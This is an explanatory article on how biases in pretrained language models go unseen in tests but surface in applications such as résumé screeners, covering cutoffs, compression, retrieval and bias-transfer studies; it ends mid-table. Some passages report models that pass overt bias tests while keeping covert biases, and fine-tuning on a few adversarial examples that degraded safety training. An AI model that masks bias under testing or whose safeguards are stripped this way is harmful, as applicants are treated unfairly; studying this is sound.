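# Why biases in pretrained AI models appear only in use, and who is responsible for finding them

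## What is a latent bias, and who stands between a model and the people it affects?

A pretrained model is an AI model trained on broad data before anyone has decided what task it will do. The main example is the general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can then summarise a contract or answer a patient's question. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named such systems "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, partly to stress that they are unfinished. Someone still has to turn the model into a working application, a step called adaptation. One way is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The other is prompting, which means giving the model written instructions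 without changing its weights.

Bias here means a property of a model that contributes to unequal treatment of social groups. Developers test for such properties before release. A latent bias does not show up in tests of the model but appears when the model is used in a particular application. This is a practical problem because several organisations usually stand between the people who run the tests and the people the bias affects.

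### From the developer to the applicant

Hiring software is one example. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) wrote that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

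Suppose one such screener runs on a general-purpose language model. The developer trained, tested and released the model with no particular employer in mind. A vendor of hiring software, the integrator, then built a product on it. The vendor's engineers prompted the model to compare a résumé with a job advertisement and return a score from 0 to 100, and they may also have fine-tuned it on past hiring decisions. The deployer is the employer that buys the product. It supplies the advertisement, sets the minimum score for an interview, and runs the screener on its own applicants. The end user is a recruiter on the employer's staff, who sees a ranked list and probably reads only the applicants near the top.

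The applicant never uses the system herself. She sends in a résumé and gets an invitation, a rejection email or no reply. She cannot see the prompt, her own score or anyone else's, and a biased rejection looks much like any other, so she has the least evidence of bias even though she has the most reason to complain.

In practice, these roles often overlap. A large employer may write its own prompts and so act as both integrator and deployer. Schneider (2022) observed in *Foundation models in brief* that prompting blurs the line between users and developers. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five has in effect built a screener, quite possibly without her employer's knowledge.

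No single party sees the whole system, however the roles are divided. The developer knows the training data but not the vendor's prompt or the employer's applicants. The employer knows whom it interviews but may see only the model's outputs. Schneider noted that this lack of access rules out explanation methods that need the model's internals, and that a small company may struggle to prove it is not accountable for the behaviour of a large provider's model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that when someone reported a harm to an application's builder, no mechanism existed even to notify the model's provider. They also stressed that one model underlies many applications. If twenty employers buy screeners built on the same model, an applicant whom the model underrates may face the same obstacle at all twenty.

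### Where the idea comes from

The idea that use can make a computer system unfair is older than language models. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias, which comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. On this account, a program can be fair when its makers release it and become unfair because of where people use it. Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about software with a known purpose, whose makers could picture the intended setting, whereas the developer of a pretrained model has no single setting to picture.

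OpenAI faced this difficulty in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights, tiny by present standards. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company looked for bias before release. The researchers used probes, inputs designed to reveal a model's tendency towards certain kinds of output, to test for bias in gender, race, religion and language preference. Among other things, they found that GPT-2 strongly associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. They acknowledged that this settled little, wrote that the field had "no standard methods by which to analyze bias", and told users to scrutinise and document the model's default behaviour themselves.

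OpenAI put the same advice into GPT-2's model card, a short document that accompanies a model and sets out its proper uses and limits. The company advised against deploying GPT-2 in systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to their intended use. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a page from which people still download the model, reproduces the passage. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes: nobody can say which biases are relevant until there is a use for them to be relevant to. (Whether a developer may fairly hand the work on is a separate argument.)

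The card still has weaknesses. Its wording fits a chatbot better than a résumé screener, since applicants do not interact with a screener in the usual sense. However, OpenAI also urged caution around any use that is sensitive to biases about human attributes, which includes hiring. The company found no statistically significant difference between its two largest versions on the gender, race and religion probes, and inferred that every version should be treated with similar caution. That rule is prudent, but the probes are limited evidence for it, since OpenAI called them "not comprehensive" when it announced the full release.

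Two years later, the Stanford report distinguished intrinsic biases from extrinsic harms. An intrinsic bias is a skewed association between social groups and traits that a researcher can measure in the model itself, without considering a particular application. Bommasani and colleagues also counted gaps in coverage as intrinsic biases, such as when a model has learned from too little text by or about a group, or treats a majority's outlook as the default. An extrinsic harm is the unequal treatment or error that people experience in a particular application.

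A bias in a pretrained model does not always cause harm, and harm can arise even when the pretrained model has little bias. Schneider gave the example of a model whose training data underrepresent African Americans. It may perform worse on text in African American English and so put Black users at a disadvantage, but the bias may harm nobody if the task is to describe plants. Conversely, the vendor of a résumé screener could fine-tune a fairly even-handed model on an employer's skewed hiring record and cause harm that the developer did little to create. Bommasani and colleagues listed adaptation data among the sources of harm, along with the choice of labels and the people who apply them. They considered tracing a given harm to its source both crucial and difficult.

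The Stanford researchers expected the model to account for much of the harm because adaptation usually takes little work compared with pretraining. Hugging Face stated more bluntly that GPT-2's bias would affect every fine-tuned version. Both claims were predictions, and the Stanford report called for research on how intrinsic biases relate to extrinsic harms. Experiments have since examined bias transfer, in which a model's biases carry over into applications.

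Bommasani and colleagues used "latent" more broadly than the definition given at the start. They called intrinsic biases latent because the harm occurs only when a model is applied, even if researchers can measure the bias beforehand. In that sense, GPT-2's link between "criminal" and men was latent even though OpenAI had found and published it. Biases that are latent in the narrower sense, meaning that tests of the model miss them, are a bigger problem for an employer or a hospital, which then gets no warning. They have also become a more pressing concern as developers train their models to avoid offensive output. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of medical language models, concluded that current safety training masks implicit biases without eliminating them, and that the remaining associations can later lead to biased decisions.

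### Harms of portrayal and harms of allocation

What counts as finding a bias depends on the kind of harm. A harm of portrayal occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Hugging Face illustrated this by having the smallest version of GPT-2 complete "The White man worked as a" five times and "The Black man worked as a" five times. The first set included a plumber, a journalist and a bus conductor. The second included a car salesman and a police sergeant, but also a slave and a "man-eating monster". Ten samples are weak evidence of how often the model writes such things, but they show that it can, and any reader will recognise the fault immediately.

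A harm of allocation occurs when a system's output leads to someone getting less of a good such as a job, medical care or money. It is much harder to recognise because no single score from the résumé screener looks prejudiced, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares results across groups. Errors that involve no stereotype can also cause this kind of harm. Bommasani and colleagues cited research on speech recognition that works poorly for speakers of African American English. In a voice assistant, this fault annoys and excludes those speakers, but if an employer uses the same technology to conduct job interviews, it can keep them from getting work.

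The usual first comparison in hiring is the selection rate ratio, the share of one group selected divided by the share of the most-selected group. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the screener passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

selection rate ratio = (40/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this employer is exactly at the threshold. If the screener had passed 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78.

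The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 to help employers avoid disparate impact. Disparate impact is the US legal term for discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more than others, and it doesn't require proof of intent. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026. Employers can still calculate the ratio if the guidelines are rescinded.

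The ratio is a crude measure, though. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women are selected, the ratio is also 0.8, but the gap is only one person. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. The women who applied may have had less of the experience the job requires, or the screener may mark down something in their résumés that has no bearing on the work. A paired test gets closer to the cause. The tester submits two résumés that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name, and compares the outcomes. If the scores differ consistently over many such pairs, that sign is causing the difference.

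### Three stages at which a bias can come into view

Anyone who runs either comparison has three options for what to run it on, and each leaves something unobserved.

| Stage | What there is to examine | Who can examine it | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The pretrained model, with no task | The developer, and outside researchers who have access | The prompt, the cut-off score, the applicants |
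| The configured application, before launch | The model together with the vendor's prompt or fine-tuning and the employer's settings | The integrator and the deployer | Who will really apply, and what recruiters will do with the scores |
| Live use | Real decisions about real people | The deployer, and at times a regulator or auditor | How the rejected applicants would have done in the job |

A test of the configured application evaluates the model and its adaptation together. As Schneider noted about evaluation in general, performance on a specific task reflects the quality of both. If the screener scores one set of names lower, that result alone does not show whether the fault lies in the model, the prompt or the way the two work together. The vendor can narrow it down by running the same résumés with a different prompt or through a different model.

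People often say that biases of this kind appear "only after deployment", which can mean either once the application is configured or only in live use. The difference determines what testing can achieve. If the bias appears once someone has written the prompt and set the cut-off, the employer can look for it with invented résumés before the screener turns down any real applicants. OpenAI asked GPT-2's deployers for this kind of study. But the bias may instead depend on conditions that exist only in operation, such as a shift in the mix of applicants after a recruitment drive, or recruiters coming to trust the top of the list more than they should. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* says that even a clinical algorithm that is fair "out of the box" may likewise become biased over time in a context different from the one in which its makers created it.

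Whether a bias can be found before launch depends partly on effort. A pre-launch test covers only what its designers thought to include, and some biases that surface in live use could have been found earlier if someone had included résumés from the right group or country. Other biases can't be found this way. Testing with invented résumés won't reveal how a tired recruiter treats the fortieth name on a list, so the employer has to keep records of its real decisions and compare them by group.

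## How can a bias be hidden in a model and appear in an application?

Six mechanisms can cause a bias to go unnoticed in tests of a model but appear when the model is used to screen résumés, and several may operate at once in a real product. An employer can catch most of them before launch by testing with invented résumés, if the test closely resembles the finished product. The effects of a screener's own past decisions mostly appear after launch.

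### A model without a task makes no decisions

A pretrained model doesn't shortlist or reject job applicants, so there are no selection rates to compare. The developer can measure associations, such as GPT-2's link between "criminal" and men, but whether these associations harm applicants depends on how a vendor and an employer use the model.

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, expressed this dependence as a formula for the harm that applications inherit from flawed pretraining data. In simplified notation:

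harm = g(pretrained model, adaptation data, adaptation method)

Nobody knows the form of g, so the formula is a definition rather than a finding. Still, it shows that two of its three inputs usually don't exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

The choice of task can greatly change the measured bias. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts covering seven kinds of task. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which a model picked the stereotypical option, so 0.5 means no preference. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which of two people should get authority or resources, it declined 22.9% of the time and picked the stereotypical option every time it answered. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it declined 1.6% of the time and scored 0.574. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on questions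 about which of two scenarios was more plausible, so it mostly chose against the stereotype.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI safety vendor Enkrypt AI, concluded that models counter stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it is indirect. Their averages across the models don't fit this very well, because the score was higher on the open decision task (0.980) than on sentence completion (0.815). The results do support the simpler point that a model has no single level of bias that an employer could look up before buying a screener.

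This mechanism is the easiest to deal with before launch, because once the vendor has written the prompt, the system produces scores that anyone with access can compare by group.

### The cutoff magnifies small gaps

The scores may differ between groups by an amount that looks too small to matter. Suppose the screener scores people from 0 to 100, and the scores of groups A and B each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If group A's mean is one point (0.1 standard deviations) higher, a randomly chosen member of group A would outscore a randomly chosen member of group B only about 53% of the time.

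Let z be the employer's cutoff, measured in standard deviations above group A's mean, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal curve that lies below z. The screener then passes a share 1 − Φ(z) of group A. The same cutoff is z + 0.1 standard deviations above group B's mean, so:

selection rate ratio = [1 − Φ(z + 0.1)] ÷ [1 − Φ(z)]

| Share of group A that passes | z | Share of group B that passes | Gap in percentage points | Selection rate ratio |
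|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 46% | 4 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 8.4% | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.76% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The model is the same in every row, but the ratio stays above the 0.8 warning line with the two looser cutoffs and falls below it with the strictest. The ratio drops because a normal curve thins out faster towards its end, so the same small shift removes a larger share of the people above a stricter cutoff. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, so an employer who tracked only that gap would think the problem was going away.

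A strict cutoff can also arise without anyone setting one. A recruiter who reads only the top ten names in effect passes 1% of the applicants if 1,000 people apply, but half of them if 20 apply. A popular vacancy can therefore produce a worse ratio than an unpopular one, even with the same software and settings.

Real scores may not behave like this example. If group B's scores were more spread out than group A's, a high cutoff could favour group B despite its lower mean. A language model may also return mostly round numbers, so raising the cutoff from 80 to 81 could exclude many applicants at once. A vendor can check for such effects before launch by calculating the ratio at every cutoff the employer might use, instead of comparing average scores. This requires a large set of test résumés, because few will pass the strictest cutoffs.

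### Safety training can leave associations in place

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which researchers call alignment. People often rate the model's answers, and the training then favours the kinds they rated highly. Raters can mark down a racist remark because they recognise it, but they may not notice that the model treats two ways of writing differently.

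The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners hear recordings of two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models short texts in African American English and in standardized American English, none of which mentioned the writer's race, and measured which traits, jobs and verdicts the models associated with the writers. One set paired 2,019 tweets with their translations into the other dialect, so that the dialect varied but the meaning stayed the same.

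The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with the standard dialect. Tests with other dialects and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

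Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits that the models openly ascribed to African Americans rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The favourability of the traits they associated with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two models may have differed in other ways too, and both are now obsolete. Still, the comparison shows that a model can do much better than its predecessor on a test that names a racial group and hardly any better on a test based on dialect.

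In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Bias against African American English was generally larger when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when they rated each alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by about 52%, though some other versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, showed no consistent increase. Unlike in Hofmann and colleagues' study, naming the dialects often made the bias worse, so safety training doesn't reliably prevent even overt bias.

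Few people write résumés in African American English, which limits how far these results apply to the screener. They apply more if it also reads cover letters, written answers or interview transcripts. The effect of comparison is relevant in any case, because a vendor might test the product by scoring applicants one at a time and then sell a version that ranks them in batches.

Associations can also survive in models that do well on standard bias tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first confirmed that GPT-4 looked unbiased on existing tests. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, for instance, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words.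 The model receives a list of words and must write one of two group labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, the preprint of the study, scored the answers like this:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female) + (share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male) − 1

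If Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An even split gives 0.

Eight models showed stereotypical associations on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one run, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight positive words and "black" to all eight negative ones. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Across the models, bias in decisions was weaker than bias in word associations. The hiring task differed from real screening because the model had to recommend each candidate for a different job. It had also written the profiles itself, so they may have differed in more than race.

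*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining, one aligned and one not. When the researchers asked openly whether the word "black" went with guilt, weapons or negative traits, alignment cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to pair the words itself, alignment raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model suggested that the aligned version treated "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours rather than races, and so did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. When the researchers replaced this model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a prompt about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

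When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, slightly against the stereotype. Employers see names on résumés, not the bare words "black" and "white", so the study's most alarming figure is weak evidence of how a résumé screener would behave. The difference between the two results does suggest a weakness in paired tests. If safety training has taught a model to handle names carefully, a test that swaps only names could find no bias even though the model still reacts to a dialect, a college or a neighbourhood.

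Models also refuse unevenly. Kumar and colleagues found that models declined 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank prompts that attached a negative description to a racial group, but only 3.4% of those that attached a positive one. When a model screens job applicants, undeserved praise for a privileged group takes interviews away from other people, because the employer has a limited number to offer, even though the same praise may seem harmless in a chatbot.

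A vendor can test for these associations before launch by varying indirect cues while keeping qualifications the same. However, it has to guess which cues matter, and it should run the test in the product's format, whether single scores or a ranking.

### Real applicants include people the tests left out

Developers and researchers have mostly tested models for gender and racial bias in fluent English, often using American stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues found the strongest stereotyping on subjects with fewer published tests, including caste, accent and country. They inferred that developers focus on the biases they have tests for, rather than those that do the most harm. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of nine kinds of bias, and the researchers did not observe how developers trained the models. An employer in India, where surnames often signal caste, could learn little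 about caste bias from a clean result on American names.

Training data can also underrepresent dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately. The paper also cites research on reward models, which score a model's answers during alignment in place of human raters. These models were on average about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect, and they often preferred the mainstream version. A group can therefore be scarce both in a model's training data and in the tests meant to reveal the effects.

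People who write English as a second language are also missing from most tests. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) added typical learners' mistakes, such as wrong prepositions and missing articles, to between 5% and 30% of the words in three standard bias tests. Learners usually make errors in 10% to 20% of their words. In one test, a model has to work out which of two workers a pronoun refers to, and the test measures how much more accurate it is when the answer fits a gender stereotype. At an error rate of 20%, this difference grew in all five models tested. It rose from 6.7 to 10.4 percentage points in the largest, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and from 29.2 to 31.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

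The results were less regular on the other two tests. In the one closest to hiring, a model must give a benefit to a man or a woman. All five models already favoured women on clean text, and at an error rate of 20% this preference grew in four of them. Errors therefore seem to amplify whatever bias a model already has, even if it doesn't work against the disadvantaged group. The experiment measured how errors change gender bias, but not whether a model marks down the person who made them. The second effect may well matter more to an applicant, and a vendor could measure it by submitting the same résumé with and without mistakes.

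The employer is usually better placed than the developer to fill these gaps before launch, because it can base test cases on last year's applications. These tests will still miss groups that have never applied before.

### The system changes after the test

The screener an employer buys may differ from the system anyone tested. The vendor may have fine-tuned the model, connected it to a collection of documents or compressed it to save money. The developer may also have released a new version under the same name.

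Fine-tuning can add a bias from an employer's past decisions, and it can also weaken the safety training that was suppressing another bias. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten adversarially chosen examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, degraded a model's safety training. Harmless examples could degrade it too. Further training may not fully repair the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that reads images as well as text. After narrow fine-tuning, one of its answers scored 95 for misalignment. Further training on harmless data lowered the score to 55, but the new answer was still judgmental and stereotypical. These experiments concern safety behaviour in general, so they give a reason to retest a fine-tuned screener but don't show that it is biased.

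A system with retrieval looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. A screener might fetch the employer's hiring guide or profiles of successful staff. In experiments with Llama models, *No Free Lunch* (2024) reported that retrieval could make answers less fair even after the researchers had removed biased documents from the collection. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found fairness problems in small models but a notable improvement in large ones, such as Llama 3 70B. A vendor can't assume that retrieval will make answers more or less fair, and still needs to test the answers after screening the documents.

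Models are usually compressed by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argued that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested, and that developers tend to evaluate the full version while many people use a compressed one. The article, published by Tech Policy Press in August, reported that compressed models kept passing the usual safety checks but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. That rate hardly varied with the degree of compression, and Ferrara acknowledged that more compression did not reliably increase bias.

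The underlying study, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), has changed since the article appeared and now has more specific results. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at several levels of compression, along with a 1-bit model derived from the Qwen model. In the main test, the models had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. These shares moved by less than 5 percentage points with compression down to 4 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below.

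The steepest fall is partly misleading because that version had broken down rather than become more prejudiced, and more than half of its answers only repeated the prompt. The 1-bit model is clearer evidence of bias because it still wrote answers and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of them, compared with 7.7% for the full Qwen model. For Gemma at 2.2 bits, one of the two AI models that judged the answers recorded a 17-point rise in endorsements, while the other recorded a rise of only 5 points.

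The current study corrects two claims in the article. Together, the usual checks flagged every version that lost a substantial share of its challenges to stereotypes in the text it went on to write, so they did not all keep passing, as the article had claimed. However, in the two versions that kept writing, the checks shifted by only 3 to 8 points, far less than the open-ended answers did. The study also found that labels overstate how much developers have compressed a model, whereas the article said they understate it. Versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight.

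An employer that runs a screener on its own computers therefore has little reason to worry about the common 4-bit versions, although Ferrara tested only two families of models. Continuing an article is also a different task from scoring a résumé. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably closer to scoring, and the 1-bit model's accuracy on those fell by 7.7 points. Ferrara cites 2026 research that found compression can flip individual answers in both directions, so the changes cancel out in the overall score. In a screener, some applicants could lose interviews and others gain them while the group averages stayed the same.

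A model's bias can also depend on whether it is set to reason, or work through intermediate steps, before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the average bias score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1, but only from 0.519 to 0.491 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Llama 3.3 it stayed at about 0.46. For OpenAI it fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but those scores came from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. A vendor that tested its screener with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could bring back a bias that it had correctly measured as small.

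A test before launch can detect any of these effects if it is run on the exact version that will go live. The vendor then has to repeat the test after each change, and the employer has to know that a change was made.

### Outputs shape later decisions and later data

An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a screener's decisions affect what anyone can learn about the screener itself. If it underrates a group, few members of that group get the chance to prove it wrong.

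The vendor can strengthen the bias by training the next version on the screener's results. In the example with a 10% cutoff, if 1,000 people from each group apply, the screener passes 100 from group A and about 84 from group B. Group A makes up half of the applicants but 54% of those who pass. If the vendor then uses the résumés that passed as examples of good candidates, the next version may treat phrases or hobbies common in group A as signs of quality. The imbalance could grow with each round, although new applicants or human decisions could also reverse it.

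Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new social biases through their own successive decisions, without retraining. This could happen in a hiring system that uses records of earlier hires to make later recommendations. If the first two people hired from one college did badly, the system might stop recommending applicants from that college and never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. Testing the model at the start would not reveal this bias, because it would not exist yet.

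One system's output can also become another's input. Many applicants now write their résumés with a chatbot, and Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models favour text written by language models. When choosing between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, models picked the one with an AI-written description more often than people did. The study didn't cover résumés, but if screening models share this preference, they would favour applicants who use a chatbot and disadvantage social groups that use chatbots less.

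A vendor can check for this kind of preference before launch by submitting each test résumé twice, once in the applicant's own words and once rewritten by a chatbot. It can also simulate a long series of hiring decisions to see whether the system drifts. But a simulation has to assume how the rejected applicants would have performed. To replace that assumption with evidence, an employer has to interview or hire some of the people its screener would have turned down.

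## Do tests of a pretrained model predict bias in the applications built on it?

A vendor building a résumé screener may want to choose the pretrained model with the best score on a bias test. The score is useful only if a model's biases carry over into what people build on it, as the Stanford report predicted. Steed, Panda and colleagues named this idea the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022).

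The strong form of the hypothesis is that the stereotypes a model absorbs in pretraining pass into the finished application and cause harm there. The weak form is that other things contribute too, but the pretrained model still mostly determines the harm. The results so far differ with how people adapt the model. Bias scores from the pretrained model have predicted little about its behavior after fine-tuning, while models adapted by prompting tend to show the same stereotypes as before, though sometimes much more weakly.

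Most of this evidence is correlations between a pretrained model's bias score and a measured gap in an application. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that high scores tend to go with large gaps, and a value near 0 means that the score doesn't help predict the gap. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the pretrained model caused the gap, because the fine-tuning data may contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining data.

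### Early studies found weak and unstable correlations

The first systematic comparison used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, scored embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words:

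association of a word = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

test score = total association of the male words − total association of the female words

The researchers then divided the score by its standard deviation. They made versions of the embeddings with more bias and with less, and trained a new system on each. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. For each system, they measured the gaps between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

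No correlation between the test and bias in the application held across tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate correlation in the pronoun task, which, like the test, concerns gender and careers. It appeared with only one of the two methods of making embeddings. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with recall was positive or negative depending on how the researchers had altered the bias. Before any alteration, systems built with one method were 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than against women, while those built with the other were 4 points less precise.

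The problem arose partly because the test and the application measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application's own test data. The correlations for the pronoun task became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even where the correlation was strong, embeddings that scored a perfect 0 still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall.

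Research on language models gave similar results. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They found few significant positive correlations between three tests of the models and bias in toxicity detection, hate speech detection and text generation. The correlation sometimes rose when the test and the application measured the same kind of bias. For example, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in an association test with toxic and non-toxic ones raised its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the other correlations remained too uncertain to rely on.

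*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) studied the application closest to hiring, which was predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers fine-tuned five BERT-family models for this task. Some tests of the pretrained models correlated strongly with the resulting gender gaps and others hardly at all, though five models are too few to show which tests are reliable. The tests were also sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Bias scores from the sentence frame "There is the ___" had a slight negative correlation with scores from "The ___ is there."

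Which model ranks as least biased can depend on the test. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked a set of models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. A vendor that picks the top-ranked model might have picked a different one if it had used another method.

An experiment that changes the model and checks whether the application changes can give stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a language model on one labelled task while correcting its bias, then fine-tuned it on new data without correction. In one experiment, the final model had to detect hate speech without raising false alarms over harmless sentences that mentioned groups such as Muslims. On a large set of artificial sentences,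 its measure of unequal false alarms was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model trained in the same two rounds with no correction. On real comments from the dataset, the measure improved only from 37.4 to 34.3.

The correction also sometimes survived a change of task, but not always strongly enough to help. After training first on occupations and then on pronouns, the corrected model had a gender gap of 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for the uncorrected one, but a model fine-tuned on pronouns alone did at least as well as either. Jin and colleagues therefore recommended testing the final application too. Their experiments show that the effects of earlier training can survive fine-tuning, but not that a test of the original pretrained model would have predicted the outcome, because the researchers made the correction in an extra round of training on a related task.

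### Changing the model barely changed the fine-tuned classifier

Steed and colleagues altered the pretrained model itself. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight successor to BERT, for two tasks. One was to recognise which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography. The data contained more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". An employer might use a classifier like this to find candidates, and would miss female surgeons whom it failed to recognise as surgeons.

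For each occupation, they measured the gap with the ratio of true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier labels correctly:

true positive ratio = (rate for biographies with she/her) ÷ (rate for biographies with he/him)

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. To score the pretrained model, they gave it sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and measured how strongly it linked each pronoun to the job:

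pronoun score = log(p_she ÷ π_she) − log(p_he ÷ π_he)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the same probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π removes any general preference for "he" or "she", so a positive score means the occupation shifts the model towards "she".

The other task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers measured the application's bias by comparing how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", with how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments overall. They scored the pretrained model by having it complete sentences about people in 50 identity groups and measuring how negative the suggested words were.

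They then changed either the model before fine-tuning or the fine-tuning data, and compared the resulting gaps with those of the ordinary classifier. In the table, a value of 1 means the pattern of gaps across occupations or identity terms stayed the same.

| Change | Correlation with the original gaps, occupations | Correlation with the original gaps, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights instead of pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
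| Uniform random noise added to the model's word embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
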